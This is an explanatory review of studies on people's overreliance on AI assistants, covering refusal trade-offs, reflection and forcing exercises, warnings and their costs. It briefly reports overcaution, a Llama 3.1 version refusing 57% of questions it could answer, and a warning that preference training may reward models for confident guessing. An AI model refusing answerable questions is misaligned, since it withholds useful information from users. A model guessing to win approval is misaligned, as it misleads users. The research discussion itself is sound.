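A system that declines to answer when it is unsure protects users even if their judgement doesn't improve, because fewer wrong answers reach them. The remaining errors will tend to be those the model is confident about, such as popular misconceptions. A cautious system can also withhold a lot of useful information. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, gave the fewest false answers when it did answer but refused 57% of the questions it could have answered.

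### Making people think before they accept

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and planned pauses to interrupt hasty decisions. Designers call these cognitive forcing functions. With AI, they may delay the system's recommendation or ask users to justify their decision. Much of this work goes back to a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), it found that forcing functions reduced overreliance compared with ordinary AI explanations, but that people disliked the most effective ones.

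Ghosh and colleagues compared two kinds of question in AI-assisted writing. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

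People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and those who considered what might go wrong missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without an exercise. People without an exercise wrongly rejected sound drafts most often, and those who looked for assumptions did so least often, though these differences could be due to chance. If the differences are real, looking for assumptions helped people tell sound drafts from flawed ones and didn't just make them more critical.

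In a second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of an accurate judgement than the group without an exercise (odds ratio 0.45). The four groups rank in exactly the reverse order of their simple averages, and the tasks with planted errors switch from harder to easier. This would happen if the analysis had accidentally predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones. In that case, the assumptions question would have roughly doubled the odds of an accurate judgement. The paper describes the two orders as consistent and doesn't explain the reversal, so the result needs clarification before anyone relies on it.

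The groups may also have differed in who stayed to the end. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, but 60 finished in the group without an exercise and only 45 in the assumptions group. If less patient people gave up, those who remained may already have been more careful before the exercise.

### Three questions for students

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) reports a larger effect. The experiment randomly assigned 342 students at a Chinese university to work alone, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and a reflection exercise. They answered 24 multiple-choice problems on reasoning, reading data and judging the credibility of claims. Everyone first answered without help, and the students with ChatGPT could then send it up to three messages per problem.

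Before giving a final answer, students in the reflection group had to state their own reason for their answer, identify which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence, and say what would make them reject its recommendation.

Students with ordinary access accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, compared with 39.7% in the reflection group (odds ratio 0.40, 95% interval 0.28 to 0.56). ChatGPT was right about two thirds of the time in both groups, so better advice can't explain the difference.

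The effect on underreliance is less clear. Ren reports that both groups accepted right recommendations at similarly high rates, but shows this only in a graph, and the other figures leave room for doubt. Students accepted 23 points fewer of the wrong recommendations, or about 8 fewer per 100 problems, yet final accuracy rose by less than 3 points, from 72.4% to 75.1%. Either they often replaced a wrong recommendation with another wrong answer, or they also rejected more right recommendations.

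The paper's measure of overall reliance doesn't settle this, because it conflicts with the paper's other figures. According to the paper, students with ordinary access gave the same final answer as ChatGPT on 59% of problems. Given how often ChatGPT was right and how often they followed its mistakes, they could have got at most about 51% of the problems right, but Ren reports 72.4%. At least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something other than what the paper describes.

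Students' confidence averaged 68 out of 100 when they worked alone, 76 with ChatGPT, and 72 with ChatGPT and reflection. Students in the reflection group also reported more accurately how much ChatGPT had influenced them than those with ordinary access, who tended to underestimate it.

All these exercises work by making people evaluate an answer before they accept it. Similarly, in Bell and colleagues' experiment, judging a claim at first reading protected people from the later effect of repetition. The exercises should help most with problems users can rework, like the students', and least with facts users never learned. Feedback on how people use an assistant, as in *Designing Against Deskilling*, has the same limit.

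### Warnings

Most chatbots already carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Some evidence suggests that warnings affect judgement. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* cites a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. Nahar and colleagues mention earlier research in which warnings led people to judge false AI answers as less accurate. However, general warnings made no reliable difference in the studies of repeated statements that Ye and colleagues combined.

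A general notice that an AI system can make mistakes may correct a user's estimate of how often it does, and so lead someone who never checks answers to start. To help users tell reliable answers from unreliable ones, the notice would also have to make them read more closely or look things up.

Many people may not need the reminder. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, participants who saw no uncertainty display often said they checked answers because they knew that AI makes mistakes, and some recalled errors from their own use. They still accepted about half of the wrong answers. Such people would learn little from a more prominent notice, but a specific one, such as a warning that the system is unreliable on recent changes in tax law, would at least help them choose which topics to check.

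### The price of caution

Reflection added about 18 seconds per problem for the students in Ren's experiment, or 30 minutes per 100 problems. It prevented about 8 wrong acceptances per 100 problems, so preventing each one took about 4 minutes. ChatGPT was wrong on a third of those problems. If a system were wrong on only 3% of questions and reflection prevented the same proportion of wrong acceptances, preventing each one would take about 45 minutes. The exercise would make sense for a medical or financial decision but not for every trivia question.

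In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people found doing both exercises more mentally demanding than answering the assumptions question alone, but they were no better at judging the drafts. They still rated the combination as the most helpful, so users' ratings of helpfulness are a poor guide to what works.

Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct responses.

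People also dislike being left without an answer. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, satisfaction with unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2 out of 5. Giving a reason raised satisfaction to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no reliable difference when they were frequent. Satisfaction with false answers was about 3, inferred from the reported averages, even though people rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. Nahar and colleagues warn that training models on people's preferences could therefore reward a model for guessing when it should decline to answer.
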